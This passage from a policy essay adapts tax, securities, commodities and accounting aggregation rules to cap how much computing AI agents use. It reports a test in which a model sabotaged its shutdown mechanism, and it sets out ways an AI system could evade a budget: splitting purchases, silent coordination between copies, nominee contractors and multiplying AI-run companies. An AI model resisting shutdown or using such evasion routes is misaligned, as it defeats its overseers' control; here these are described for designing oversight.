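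The section makes some of these arrangements harder. If X and Y were married, each would count as owning the other's shares, and the companies would be a group again. A spouse is exempt only if they own no shares in the company directly and take no part in running it, among other conditions. The section also ignores some shares that an owner has placed with friendly holders. A parent with 70% of a company falls short of the 80% line, but if a trust that pays deferred compensation to the company's staff holds the other 30%, the section ignores the trust's shares and treats the parent as owning 100%. Shares stay in the calculation if ignoring them would break up a group, so this rule works only against the taxpayer.

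Brother-sister groups can overlap. Suppose X owns 80% of one company, 50% of a second and 20% of a third, and Y owns the rest of each. The second company shares 70% identical ownership with each of the others, but the first and third share only 40%. The second therefore belongs to two groups, and the section assigns it to just one, under Treasury regulations. An AI budget would need a similar tie-breaker, fixed in advance. Otherwise a program might count the same hours twice, or an operator might assign them to whichever group had room left in its budget.

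Other laws borrow this definition. Tax Notes gives the example of certain tax credits for creating jobs, which treat all of a group's employees as working for a single employer. For these laws, the same five or fewer people must also own at least 80% of each company. That condition used to apply to the surtax exemption too, and was at issue in the 1982 case *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer*. Arthur Vogel owned about 77% of a fertiliser company and most of a popcorn company. The tax authority reached 80% of the fertiliser company by adding the shares of its other owner, who had no stake in the popcorn company. The Court held that a person counts towards the 80% only if he owns shares in every company in the supposed group. Congress removed the condition from the main definition in 2004. Under the remaining test, Vogel's two companies would be a group because he alone owned more than 50%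 of each.

A program can easily run the overlap test once it has the share registers. The test's timing rule suits yearly profits better than computing budgets. A company counts as a member for the year if it belonged to the group for at least half of the days before 31 December, even if it has since left. The same rule applied to a thirty-day month would let R2 join R for fourteen days, use all 500 of its hours on R's work and leave without affecting R's total.

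### Traders with one decision-maker

Position limits resemble a resource budget more closely. They cap how many futures contracts a speculator may hold. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets position limits for 25 core contracts, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) gives their purpose as preventing the harms of excessive speculation.

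A trader could get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. The CFTC has long required a person to add up all positions whose trading they control or in which they own at least a 10% interest. It also adds together the positions of people who act under an express or implied agreement. The 10% threshold is far below the sanctions office's 50%. For R, it would bring in everything that Companies A, B and D hold, giving 1,500 hours before anyone considered R2.

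Such a low threshold also catches owners who have no part in the trading, so the rules exempt businesses that trade independently. An owner and a company they partly own can keep their positions separate if the two don't know each other's trading decisions, use separately developed trading systems, don't share the staff who decide on trades, and have written procedures that stop information about trades from passing between them. A similar exemption covers clients who leave their trading to an independent account controller, a professional who decides on trades without the client's day-to-day direction.

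An owner cannot qualify simply by avoiding knowledge of a company's trading. Where the rules refer to what an owner "should be aware" of, the CFTC treats the owner as aware of that trading if they can in effect control the company or routinely have access to the relevant information. This test would work well for AI systems, because an operator's software can list which systems have permission to read which logs, but it is hard to establish what a system "knows".

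In 2016 the CFTC added a clause requiring anyone who holds or controls positions in several accounts or funds with "substantially identical" trading strategies to add those positions together, even if an exemption would otherwise let them be counted separately. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes That Affect Hedge and Private Equity* describes the clause as an extension of the idea of control. Institutional investors had objected that the proposal was vague and would apply to people who neither controlled the funds nor knew what they traded.

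The clause has hardly been used. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025) reports that CFTC staff will not recommend enforcing it unless someone wilfully circumvents the limits. Staff have issued a series of letters to this effect since the rule took effect in February 2017, after firms complained that compliance was impractical. The latest letter lasts until the Commission writes a new rule. Under it, traders who claim an exemption need not file a notice unless the Commission or an exchange requests one, in which case they have five business days. In April 2026 the CFTC said that traders do not submit the reports set out in the regulation and called its own estimates of that paperwork "hypothetical".

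Nearly ten years of experience therefore provide little evidence on whether adding up lookalike accounts prevents evasion, but they suggest that "substantially identical" is burdensome to apply, at least for outsiders who must find out what a fund is doing. An AI operator has an easier job because it can directly compare the model files and instructions of its own systems. The exception for wilful circumvention would be harder to borrow because it depends on a state of mind.

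### Investors who agree to act together

Section 13(d) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires disclosure from anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares. Under Rule 13d-3, a beneficial owner is anyone who has the power, alone or with others, to vote or sell the shares, even through an informal understanding. Putting the shares in a nominee's name therefore doesn't avoid disclosure. Rule 13d-5 covers people who agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of a company's shares. From the date of the agreement, it treats the group as owning all the shares its members own. Three investors with 2% each who made such an agreement would have to disclose their combined 6%, even if none of them bought another share.

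Proving an agreement is much harder than reading a share register. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Morales v. Quintel Entertainment* (2001) that the agreement can be informal and that circumstantial evidence can prove it. A year later, in *Hallwood Realty Partners v. Gotham Partners*, the same court upheld a finding that several investors were not a group, although they had bought into the same business and had talked to each other about it. Judges have to infer from the investors' behaviour whether they were following a joint plan or had each decided separately to pursue the same opportunity.

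In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave some guidance on when shareholders become a group. Shareholders who merely exchange views about a company do not. But if a large investor tells others that he is about to disclose his stake because he wants them to buy first, and they do, he may have formed a group with them even if no one promised anything.

### Copies, common operators and strangers

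The table applies the three tests to AI agents, with the operator in the place of the owner.

| Test | Copies of one model with different operators | Agents with one operator | Unrelated agents that start to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax: identical ownership | Separate | Added together | Separate |
| Commodities: control, ownership or agreement | Separate | Added together unless they run independently | Added together if there is an express or implied agreement |
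| Securities: agreement to act together | Separate | Added together if the operator directs them | Added together from the date of the agreement |

None of the tests adds copies together merely because they are copies. Even the clause on identical strategies applies only when one person holds or controls positions in both accounts, so it doesn't affect strangers who happen to trade alike. This is sensible for most purposes, since two companies that license the same accounting software are still separate companies.

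Coordination may be harder to detect between copies of a model than between investors, though. People who want to coordinate usually have to communicate, so regulators look for meetings, messages and suspicious timing. Two copies may need none of this. Suppose both receive the same list of a hundred numbered tasks, and each knows that the other has it. One copy has an odd identification number and the other has an even one. Each might decide to take the odd or even tasks to match its own number, expecting the other to reason in the same way. They would then have divided the work without communicating, and an investigator looking for an agreement would find no evidence of one.

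The commodities exemption deals with this better than the securities rule because it requires separate trading systems. Two copies of a model would fail that requirement even if their operator had blocked all communication between them. But a budget that adopted the requirement unchanged would be too strict, because no two copies could ever qualify as independent, even though what agents are trying to do matters more than whether they are built alike.

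### How to count AIs

Arbel and colleagues base their answer on goals. "Thin" identity, which connects an action to a responsible human, is enough to identify the operator behind R and R2. Whether R and R2 are one agent or two is a question of "thick" identity, which the article explains with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does something wrong.

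If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't change Betty's behaviour, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. In another version, each twin is content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty has done, and may give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. Here the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both. If R and R2 were like this second pair, a cap on R alone would only move the work to R2.

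It is hard to tell which pair of twins a given set of AI agents resembles. An agent's instructions and memory change while it runs, some instances exist for only a few minutes, and agents built on different companies' models can work closely together. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internal numbers. Behaviour can also mislead, because two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

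A little experimental evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether other copies exist. Arbel and colleagues cite work by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. In its tests, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again, the models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. That may be right, but the effect was fairly small, and the dramatic wording could have changed the models' behaviour for other reasons.

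The proposed A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run, is meant to spare outsiders from having to settle these questions. The owner gives a managing AI a secret digital key, and an act counts as the A-corp's only if it carries a signature derived from that key. The manager can issue tokens that give other agents limited powers. One token might let an instance inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let an instance approve purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the token's limits, and doesn't need to know whether it dealt with the same instance yesterday. Investigators can later trace any action through the tokens to the secret key, and from there to the owner.

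This record would help with a budget, as long as somebody adds up the tokens. If a manager gave seventeen instances a $100 token each, every purchase could be within its limit while the A-corp spent $1,700.

A signature shows which A-corp acted, but not whether the agents inside it share a goal. The argument that they do rests on incentives and selection. AI agents need computing power to run, and the A-corp owns it, so its managers have a strong reason to give wide permissions only to agents that share their goals, and to monitor those agents afterwards. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources or lose them to agents with other plans, and will eventually fail. The survivors should each behave like one coherent agent, which the law can deter with fines and damages.

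The paper describes this as what would happen in equilibrium, and no A-corps exist yet to test it on. Ordinary companies face similar selection pressure and still employ many people who pursue their own interests, sometimes for years. A budget has to work from its first month, before selection has had time to remove anyone.

Selection also wouldn't prevent one goal from being spread over several A-corps. The authors think AI systems are unlikely to set up a new A-corp for every instance, because each one would cost money to register and fund, and would make internal work harder. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T doesn't get a new allowance with every subsidiary. The surtax exemption did reward owners for multiplying companies, and a cap of 1,000 hours for each A-corp would likewise reward multiplying A-corps.

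A-corps would have to disclose their human owners, so a program could run the overlap test on them and apply a single budget to those with the same owners. The test would still miss two A-corps that had unconnected owners but were managed by AIs with a shared goal. Those AIs could act like the second pair of twins, with one A-corp taking the risks and the other keeping the computing power.

Other scholars object to companies run by software at all. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses because he expects such companies to be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could impose requirements at points that are hard to avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would leave responsibility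 with people and the companies that deploy AI agents, and think existing commercial and technical constraints already provide much of the control needed.

Limited liability is another possible weakness, because an owner normally risks only what he has put into the company and could put very little into a dangerous A-corp. The proposed answer is that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has inadequate capital or serves as a cover for fraud, and that owners' liability could be extended if experience shows a need.

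They also address the objections that they anthropomorphise AI systems, that an AI system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop, and that A-corps could help bring about an AI oligarchy in which people gradually lose power. Their position on the first is modest, since it requires only that AI agents respond to incentives, whether or not they are conscious. The worry about oligarchy bears more directly on budgets, because an A-corp gives an AI system a lawful way to accumulate money and computing power. Proponents see those resources as leverage over the system, because an agent with something to lose can be deterred. Someone who fears accumulation itself would want a cap, and it would have to cover linked A-corps.

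### Affiliates in AI law

Legislators have started to include aggregation rules in AI statutes, but these rules combine companies, not agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, imposes its heaviest duties on large developers of the most advanced models. A developer counts as large if, "together with its affiliates", it had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A developer with revenue of $300 million and a sister company with another $300 million would therefore count as large, even if the sister company did no AI work.

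This prevents a developer from staying small on paper by booking its sales through another company. But control is a standard, not a bright-line rule. The statute also requires large developers to address the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the statute does not specify how to attribute such an evasion when a system consists of millions of instances or starts subagents. A regulator could therefore know which companies to count as one without knowing whether to count R and R2 as one.

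### When R2 belongs in R's total

Threshold attribution gave R a total of 1,200 hours. Adding R2's 500 raises it to 1,700, which is 700 over the cap. R and R2 would exceed the cap even without the companies' hours, since R's own 600 hours and R2's 500 total 1,100.

Adding R2 is right if the operator can move hours or work between the two, or if both are working towards the same result. The tax rule suggests giving the whole group one allowance and charging it once, so that no hours count twice.

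If the copies have different operators, adding their hours together would penalize customers for their choice of supplier. Suppose a hospital runs R and an unconnected games studio runs R2. If their copies shared a cap, the studio could use up the hospital's allowance in a busy month. With 2,000 customers on the same model, a joint cap of 1,000 hours would leave each with half an hour on average. Customers would move to a rival model whether or not it was safer, and the cap would not have limited any one agent's power.

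The harder case is one operator with two copies doing unrelated jobs, say R designing components and R2 running the payroll. Most of the commodities exemption could apply here. R2 would keep its own allowance if neither copy could read the other's logs or send it instructions, if no hours could pass between them, and if they had different tasks. A program can check the first two conditions from permissions and transfer records, but not the third, because an operator can describe two halves of one job as different tasks. Operators would also have a reason to abuse the exemption, since every additional "independent" copy would bring another 1,000 hours. A person should approve each separate allowance before the copy starts, and a second cap on the operator's total would limit the damage from a wrong approval.

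For agents that start out as strangers, the securities rule provides a date to start counting from, which is the date of their agreement. The rule needs some adjustment because accelerator-hours, unlike shares, are used up. Suppose an outside agent has 300 hours for the month and has used 200 of them on its own work when it agrees, on the 20th, to pool its computing with R. Only the remaining 100 can help R, so R's total should rise from 1,700 to 1,800. The agreement also has to be about computing, just as a securities group needs an agreement about shares. If R merely buys a translation from the other agent, the seller's unused hours should not count toward R's total, because otherwise every supplier R paid would count as part of R.

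## Counting what is controlled without being owned

A 50% ownership threshold misses Company D's 300 accelerator-hours, although System R decides how D uses them. It also misses Contractor H's 150 hours, because nobody can own shares in a person. To count these hours, an attribution rule has to cover what R controls as well as what it owns. Accountants have written the most detailed rules of this kind, because a company can otherwise hide debts in businesses it runs but doesn't own.

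### Why a parent reports all of a subsidiary

When one company (the parent) controls another (the subsidiary), the parent normally has to publish consolidated accounts, which present the two as one business. Suppose a parent owns 80% of a subsidiary that has assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million. The parent adds the full $100 million and $60 million to its own figures, not 80% of each. The subsidiary's assets exceed its debts by $40 million, and the parent shows the outside shareholders' 20% share of that, $8 million, on a separate line.

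The parent reports the whole subsidiary because it controls all of it, even though outside shareholders may receive a fifth of the profits. Accountants also cancel out dealings inside the group, so a loan from the parent to the subsidiary doesn't appear as an extra asset. An operator would need to do the same if D rented 50 of its hours to R. Otherwise those hours would be counted twice, once as D's and again as R's.

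### Power without a majority

The IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10, contains the control test that companies use in much of the world outside the United States. An investor controls another entity only if it has all of the following:

- power, which means existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns;
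- exposure to variable returns, which means that it gains or loses according to how the entity performs;
- the ability to use its power to affect those returns.

The last condition excludes people who make decisions for somebody else's benefit, such as a fund manager who works for a modest fee.

An investor can have power with less than half of the votes. IFRS 10 includes these examples:

| Investor's votes | Other shareholders | Further facts | Power? |
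|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Thousands, none with more than 1% | They have no arrangement to consult each other | Yes |
| 45% | Two with 26% each, three with 1% each | None | No |
| 40% | Twelve with 5% each | The investor may appoint, remove and set the pay of the managers | Yes |
| 35% | Three with 5% each, many with 1% or less | Shareholders cast 75% of all votes at recent meetings | No |

The investor with 45% lacks power because the two large shareholders can together outvote it. The investor with 35% also lacks power, because shareholders usually cast 75% of the votes and it would need more than half of those, or about 38%. The investor with 40% closely resembles R, which holds 40% of D and also has a contractual right. It makes no difference whether the investor with 40% has ever used its own right or is likely to. This suits a resource budget, which limits what a system is able to use.

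A right can also count before the investor can exercise it. In another example, an investor has agreed to buy a majority of a company's shares in 25 days, and the existing shareholders need 30 days' notice to hold a meeting. The investor already has power because nobody can change the company's policies before the purchase goes through. If the purchase were six months away, the existing shareholders would still have power. An operator could apply the same reasoning to software. If R could take over D's computing account within an hour, and D's staff would need a day to stop it, R already controls the account.

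Section 318 of the US tax code treats any option to buy shares as ownership of them, whereas IFRS 10 excludes options that the holder has no practical ability to exercise, including those priced too high for any sensible investor. The tax rule is safer for an AI resource budget, because a system that pursues computing hours rather than profit might pay that price anyway.

If an investor's rights are unclear, accountants look for evidence that it can direct the business in practice. The best evidence is that the investor can choose the business's managers without a formal right to do so, or that the same person runs both companies. The business's dependence on the investor for money, technology or staff carries less weight. If control is still unclear, the IFRS Foundation's standard treats the investor as not having it. An operator would probably want the opposite default for a safety cap,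 counting hours when control over them is unclear until a person has reviewed them.

### Enron and the 3% test

The best-known failure of a consolidation rule involved Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships created for one narrow purpose. American accounting rules at the time let a company leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3% of the value of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk.

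An entity with assets of $100 million therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider. It could borrow the rest, and its debts would not appear in the accounts of the company that created it, however closely the two worked together.

One of Enron's partnerships, JEDI, began as a $500 million joint venture with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The partners shared control of JEDI, so Enron reported its share of the gains and losses but left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to leave JEDI and invest in a larger partnership. Enron would then have to consolidate JEDI unless it found a new partner, so it helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, form a partnership called Chewco, which bought CalPERS's interest. Kopper managed Chewco and reported to Andrew Fastow, who became Enron's chief financial officer.

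In November 2001 Enron admitted accounting errors involving Chewco and another partnership, which Fastow ran. The company added between $561 million and $711 million of debt to its accounts for each year from 1997 to 2000, and reduced its 1999 profit by $248 million, or more than a quarter. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

According to Powers and colleagues, Enron had to correct its accounts because some of the entities did not meet the two conditions. If Enron had designed those transactions properly, it could have kept the debt off its balance sheet without breaking the rules, so the rule was weak as well as its enforcement. The investigators were members of Enron's own board and could not force anyone to talk, and Fastow and Kopper declined to answer most questions. But Enron's corrections confirm the main figures.

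### The banks' way round the replacement

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, replaced the 3% test in 2003 with an interpretation called FIN 46. Whoever stood to bear most of an entity's expected losses, or to receive most of its expected returns, now had to consolidate it.

This affected banks that ran conduits, entities that buy companies' unpaid invoices and other assets with money from short-term investors. The finance magazine CFO reported in 2003 that Citigroup's conduits alone held about $55 billion. A bank that consolidated its conduits would have to hold capital equal to 8% of those assets, so most banks looked for a way to avoid consolidation.

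The most popular solution was to sell an outsider a note that absorbed the first losses. The bank estimated the conduit's expected losses, made the note slightly larger than that estimate, and offered enough interest to attract a buyer. The buyer then bore most of the expected losses, so it had to consolidate the conduit instead of the bank. GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reports that bankers and accountants had hedge funds in mind as buyers.

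In CFO's illustration, a conduit has $100 million of assets and expected losses of 0.2%, or $200,000. A $200,000 note paying 25% interest would cost $50,000 a year. The old test would have required $3 million from an independent owner, so the new one could in this case be avoided with one-fifteenth as much outside money. The bank also still covered losses beyond the note, so if the conduit lost $5 million, the note's buyer would lose $200,000 and the bank might have to pay most of the rest.

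The weakness was the use of an average. A resource budget would have the same weakness if it counted a company's hours against whoever used most of them in a normal month. R could let an outsider use the hours in quiet months and keep the right to take all of them whenever R needed them.

Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that conduit borrowing began to fall when the board first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. These banks also paid for costly restructuring to avoid consolidation. The rule therefore reduced some of the activity and pushed some of it into new legal forms. *FASB Failure to Regulate* is more critical and blames the board's rules for letting sponsors avoid capital requirements without measuring the risks properly.

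The board changed the test again in 2009. The current version applies to variable interest entities, which are broadly those whose shareholders have invested too little to carry the risks, or lack the usual power to make decisions. Counting votes would not show who runs such an entity. A company must consolidate it if the company has both

- the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance, and
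- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

This is close to IFRS 10. Selling a small note no longer helps much, because the bank still makes the decisions and could suffer significant losses. To avoid consolidation, it would have to give up its power, or at least appear to. Bens and Monahan's evidence covers only the 2003 test, so it doesn't show how often companies do this.

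The 2009 rules also address a drawback of counting everything, which is that some consolidated assets don't add to a bank's own risk. Ronen and Sagat (2009) point out in *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* that a bank can show these assets separately. An operator could similarly keep a separate column for hours that R directs but can't use for its own work.

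### Control by contract in Deans Knight

A Canadian tax case shows what can happen when a rule recognises only control through shares. A Canadian company can deduct past losses from later profits, but it loses this right if someone acquires control of it and it stops carrying on the business that made the losses. Parliament intended this restriction to stop people buying failed companies for their tax losses.

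The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) describes how buyers avoided an early version of the rule. The 1958 rule applied when more than half of a company's shares passed to people who had owned none at the end of the year in which it made the loss. A buyer could keep the losses by buying one share before that year ended, as a tax writer pointed out in 1960. Parliament changed the test to control in 1963. The courts interpret this as control in law, which means owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

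In 2008 a struggling drug research company, Forbes Medi-Tech, had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits. It moved its business into a new parent company and made an investment agreement with Matco, a venture capital firm. Matco paid $3 million for a loan note that it could convert into 35% of the votes and 79% of the equity. The parent kept shares with the other 65% of the votes, and Matco guaranteed it at least $800,000 for them.

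The agreement gave Matco much more influence than 35% of the votes would suggest:

- Forbes could not issue shares, pay dividends, change its by-laws or sign contracts without Matco's consent.
- Forbes could take up no activity except a new business that Matco would find for it. It could refuse that business, but Matco would then no longer owe the guaranteed $800,000.
- The parent promised its best efforts to put one person chosen by Matco on the three-member board, and to have the other two directors resign once Forbes had accepted the new business.

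Matco found a fund manager, which used the company to raise money from the public and invest it. The company changed its name to Deans Knight and set its old losses against the new profits. The tax authority refused nearly $65 million of these deductions and credits, according to Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown on offensive corporate loss trading*.

The parties had been careful to avoid giving Matco control under the share test. If every shareholder had signed the agreement, the courts could have treated it as part of the company's constitution, and Matco would have had control in law. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through a separate company, which did not sign.

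Both sides accepted that Matco had never acquired control as the rule used the term. Seven of the eight judges still decided for the tax authority, under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which denies benefits that a taxpayer obtains by following the letter of tax law while defeating its purpose. Justice Malcolm Rowe wrote for the majority that the share test was only a rough proxy for what worried Parliament, and that Matco had obtained the "functional equivalent" of control. In his view, the company was not really free to refuse Matco's proposal, because it was short of money and had no alternative.

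Justice Suzanne Côté dissented. She wrote that Parliament knew the difference between control in law and control in fact, since it used both tests in the same Act and had chosen control in law here. She argued that an ordinary contract could not be equivalent to a company's constitution, because courts enforce the two differently and shareholders remain free to vote as they like despite a contract. She also objected that functional equivalence had no known limits. On the facts, she relied on the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses and believed that the parent had a real choice about selling its remaining shares.

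The majority has the better argument about Matco, whose agreement left the other owners able to vote but with almost nothing to decide. Côté's concern about boundaries is still serious, and the majority itself explained why a broad test of control in fact would have caught too much. Under such a test, a lender who rescued a company on harsh terms might count as controlling it, even if the lender never used its influence.

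The parties signed their agreement in March 2008 and the Court ruled in May 2023. For a resource budget, that delay matters as much as the result. An operator that checks a budget every month could avoid most such disputes by listing in advance the contractual rights that count as control, such as the right to veto contracts, choose managers or decide what a company's computers do.

### Controlling a company and controlling its hours

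Whether R controls D depends on the test:

| Test | Does R control D? |
|---|---|
| Canadian share test | No, because R can't elect a majority of the board |
| FIN 46, as issued in 2003 | No, if R's 40% stake is its only interest in D |
| IFRS 10 | Yes, if computing is D's main business |
| Current US test for variable interest entities | Yes, if D is such an entity and computing is its main business |

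The condition about D's main business shows where accounting and budgets differ. Suppose D were a bakery with 300 accelerator-hours. Deciding how the bakery used them would not give R control of it for accounting purposes, because the bakery's profits depend on bread, but R could still use all 300 hours.

A 2015 ruling on leases raises the same problem. The committee that interprets the IFRS Foundation's standards considered a company that exists only to lease one asset to one customer. The right to use the asset doesn't normally give the customer power over the company, because the company's returns depend on things like collecting the rent and selling the asset afterwards. If a budget copied this approach, R could lease all of such a company's hours without any of them counting as R's.

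A budget should therefore apply the control test to the hours themselves, and count them against R if R can decide what they are used for. If R's contract covered only 100 of D's 300 hours, only those 100 would count. IFRS 10, an accounting standard, is a partial precedent because it treats a fully ring-fenced part of a company as a separate entity.

The rule on delegated power also needs changing. Under IFRS 10, anyone whom a single party can dismiss without giving a reason is an agent, and an agent doesn't control what it manages. An operator can normally switch off its AI system at any time, so a literal reading of the rule would make R its operator's agent in everything, and R would control nothing. The operator's power to stop R should not affect R's total.

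A system may also direct computing that it can't use for its own tasks. If R schedules jobs in a hospital's data centre, counting all of the centre's hours would put R over its cap on the first day. The operator can leave these hours out, or put them in the separate column, as long as R can schedule the hospital's jobs but can't submit or alter them. A program can check this from R's permissions.

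Control is also an incomplete test for subagents, as Armstrong's helper showed. Under IFRS 10, helping to design an entity doesn't by itself give an investor control of it. The investor may have control if it keeps the right to step in when something important happens, even if nothing has happened yet. An operator could apply this rule to subagents that R can redirect in an emergency, but the rule wouldn't cover one that R starts and never contacts again.

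A control test should supplement the ownership rule, not replace it. Under IFRS 10, when two investors can direct a company only by acting together, neither controls it individually, so R's half of Company A would not count as control. CalPERS and Enron were in this position with JEDI. A control test alone would therefore drop the 600 hours that A and B hold. With both rules, D's 300 hours raise R's total from 1,700 to 2,000.

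### People who act on instructions

Contractor H rents 150 hours in his own name because R told him to. In agency law, an agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A contract the agent makes within his authority generally binds the principal, often even if the other party didn't know there was a principal. Courts today would treat R's human operator as the principal, since an AI system has no legal personality, but a budget can attribute the hours to whichever system gave the instructions.

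A nominee often holds an asset under a trust. The nominee is the legal owner, but somebody else gets the benefit and can usually tell the nominee what to do with the asset. Canadian courts treat a trust differently from an ordinary contract, even under the strict share test. As Côté explained in her dissent, a trustee must act for the beneficiary and so isn't a free actor, whereas a shareholder who signs a voting agreement is still legally free to break it. A budget shouldn't depend on that distinction, because R gets the same hours whether H promises them in a trust deed or in an email.

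IFRS 10 goes further and includes "de facto agents", people whom an investor can direct to act on its behalf even without a contract. Possible signs are that the investor gave or lent the person money for their stake, that the person has agreed not to sell it without the investor's approval, or that the two have a close business relationship, such as that between a professional adviser and a major client. The last sign could apply to most successful freelancers, and the IFRS Foundation leaves it to judgement whether someone is a de facto agent.

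An operator can look at four more concrete facts:

| Question | H as a nominee | H as an ordinary supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | R repays whatever the hours cost, plus a fee | R pays an agreed price, and H covers his own costs |
| Who gives instructions? | R decides which jobs run on the machines | H decides how to do the work |
| Who bears a loss? | R pays if a job fails or takes longer | H pays |
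| Who may end the arrangement? | R, at will, and it can take over the unused hours | Either side under the contract, and H keeps his hours |

Suppose the hours cost $2 each and H's job unexpectedly takes 250 of them instead of 150. If R repays the rental bill, R's cost rises from $300 to $500 and H loses nothing. If H has instead agreed to do the job for $400, he spends $500 and loses $100. A program can detect the difference by comparing H's rental bills with R's payments, provided it has access to both.

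These facts can conflict, as IFRS 10's examples about fund managers show. A manager who holds 2% of a fund, and whom the investors can dismiss only for breach of contract, is an agent. On the same terms, a manager who holds 20% may have enough at stake to count as controlling the fund. But that manager is an agent if an independent board can decline to renew the contract each year and other managers could do the job.

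Whether the right to dismiss a hired person shows control depends on who can use the hours afterwards, since a client can dismiss a translator at will without controlling the translator's computer. Every customer tells a supplier what to deliver, so instructions suggest a nominee only if they extend to what the machines do. In the example, H rents the hours on R's instructions and for R's use, so all 150 count and R's total reaches 2,150, which is 1,150 over the cap.

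A program could establish much of this from payment records and the access keys R holds, but it couldn't detect a threat, a favour or an unwritten understanding.

### When the contractor sells a result

Now suppose that R buys a finished result from H, say the best shape for a turbine blade, for a fixed price of $400, and gets no access to any machine. H chooses the computers and the method. He might use 150 hours, or find a shortcut and use 20, and he keeps whatever he saves.

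H is then an ordinary supplier by every sign in the table, so his hours don't count as R's, and R's total falls back to 2,000. This holds even if R is his only customer, because under IFRS 10 a supplier's dependence on its main customer doesn't by itself give the customer power over it. The rule is sensible, since otherwise a buyer would count as controlling every small firm that relied on it.

But R has obtained the results of up to 150 accelerator-hours of computing without using any of its allowance. It could order ten such results from ten contractors, and the cap would not limit how much computing others did for R.

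If R sends H a program and pays him for the output, the hours should clearly count as R's, because R has decided what the machines do, even if H chooses where to run them. But if H receives only a description of the problem and works out how to solve it, H has made the important decisions.

For that supplier, the operator could set a separate limit on what R spends on outside results. It could also convert the price into hours. If computing costs $2 an hour and H doesn't work at a loss, a $400 result can't contain more than 200 hours. Adding those would bring R's total to 2,200, which is 50 more than if H's actual 150 hours were counted, because the price also covers his time and profit. The operator should convert prices only for results that suppliers produce mainly by computing, since a $400 translation done by a person may involve almost none. The conversion would also count too few hours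 if a supplier charged less than the computing cost. If a friend sold R the same result for $40, it would add only 20 hours to R's total.

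## Treating many small transactions as one

System R's budget has two limits. The attribution rules so far have dealt only with the first, a cap of 1,000 accelerator-hours. The second requires human approval for any single purchase above 100 hours. R bought the 600 hours in its own account as eight purchases of 75, one a day, so none needed approval. Splitting works only against a limit that applies to each transaction separately. It doesn't help R against the cap, because the hours add up to 600 however R buys them.

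American law has had such a limit for cash since 1970. Banks add up each customer's cash transactions for the day, which takes only arithmetic. Separately, a customer who splits transactions commits a crime if his purpose is to avoid the limit.

### The same-day total

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report to the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Investigators receive the report, but the transaction can still go ahead. If banks considered each transaction separately, a customer with $18,000 could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 twice in one afternoon.

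The regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation* treats several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank has to combine transactions from all its domestic branches and include those that other people make on the customer's behalf. It totals cash in and cash out separately, so paying in $6,000 and withdrawing $6,000 on the same day doesn't require a report. Deposits at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

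The rule also applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong to the same person. The casino version, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing whatever its employees learn at work, including from its books and logs. An operator could likewise treat itself as knowing everything in R's purchase records, whether or not anyone has read them.

Because the bank's total covers only one business day, a customer can pay in exactly $10,000 every working day, or $50,000 a week, without the bank ever having to file a report. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business that receives cash from customers must report once related payments within 12 months exceed $10,000. Somebody then has to decide which payments are related, which is easy for instalments on one car but harder when a customer keeps coming back for different goods.

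### The offence of structuring

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* reports that before 1986, several appeals courts did not treat splitting transactions as a crime, which made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money in small amounts. Congress then created a separate offence. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now forbids structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

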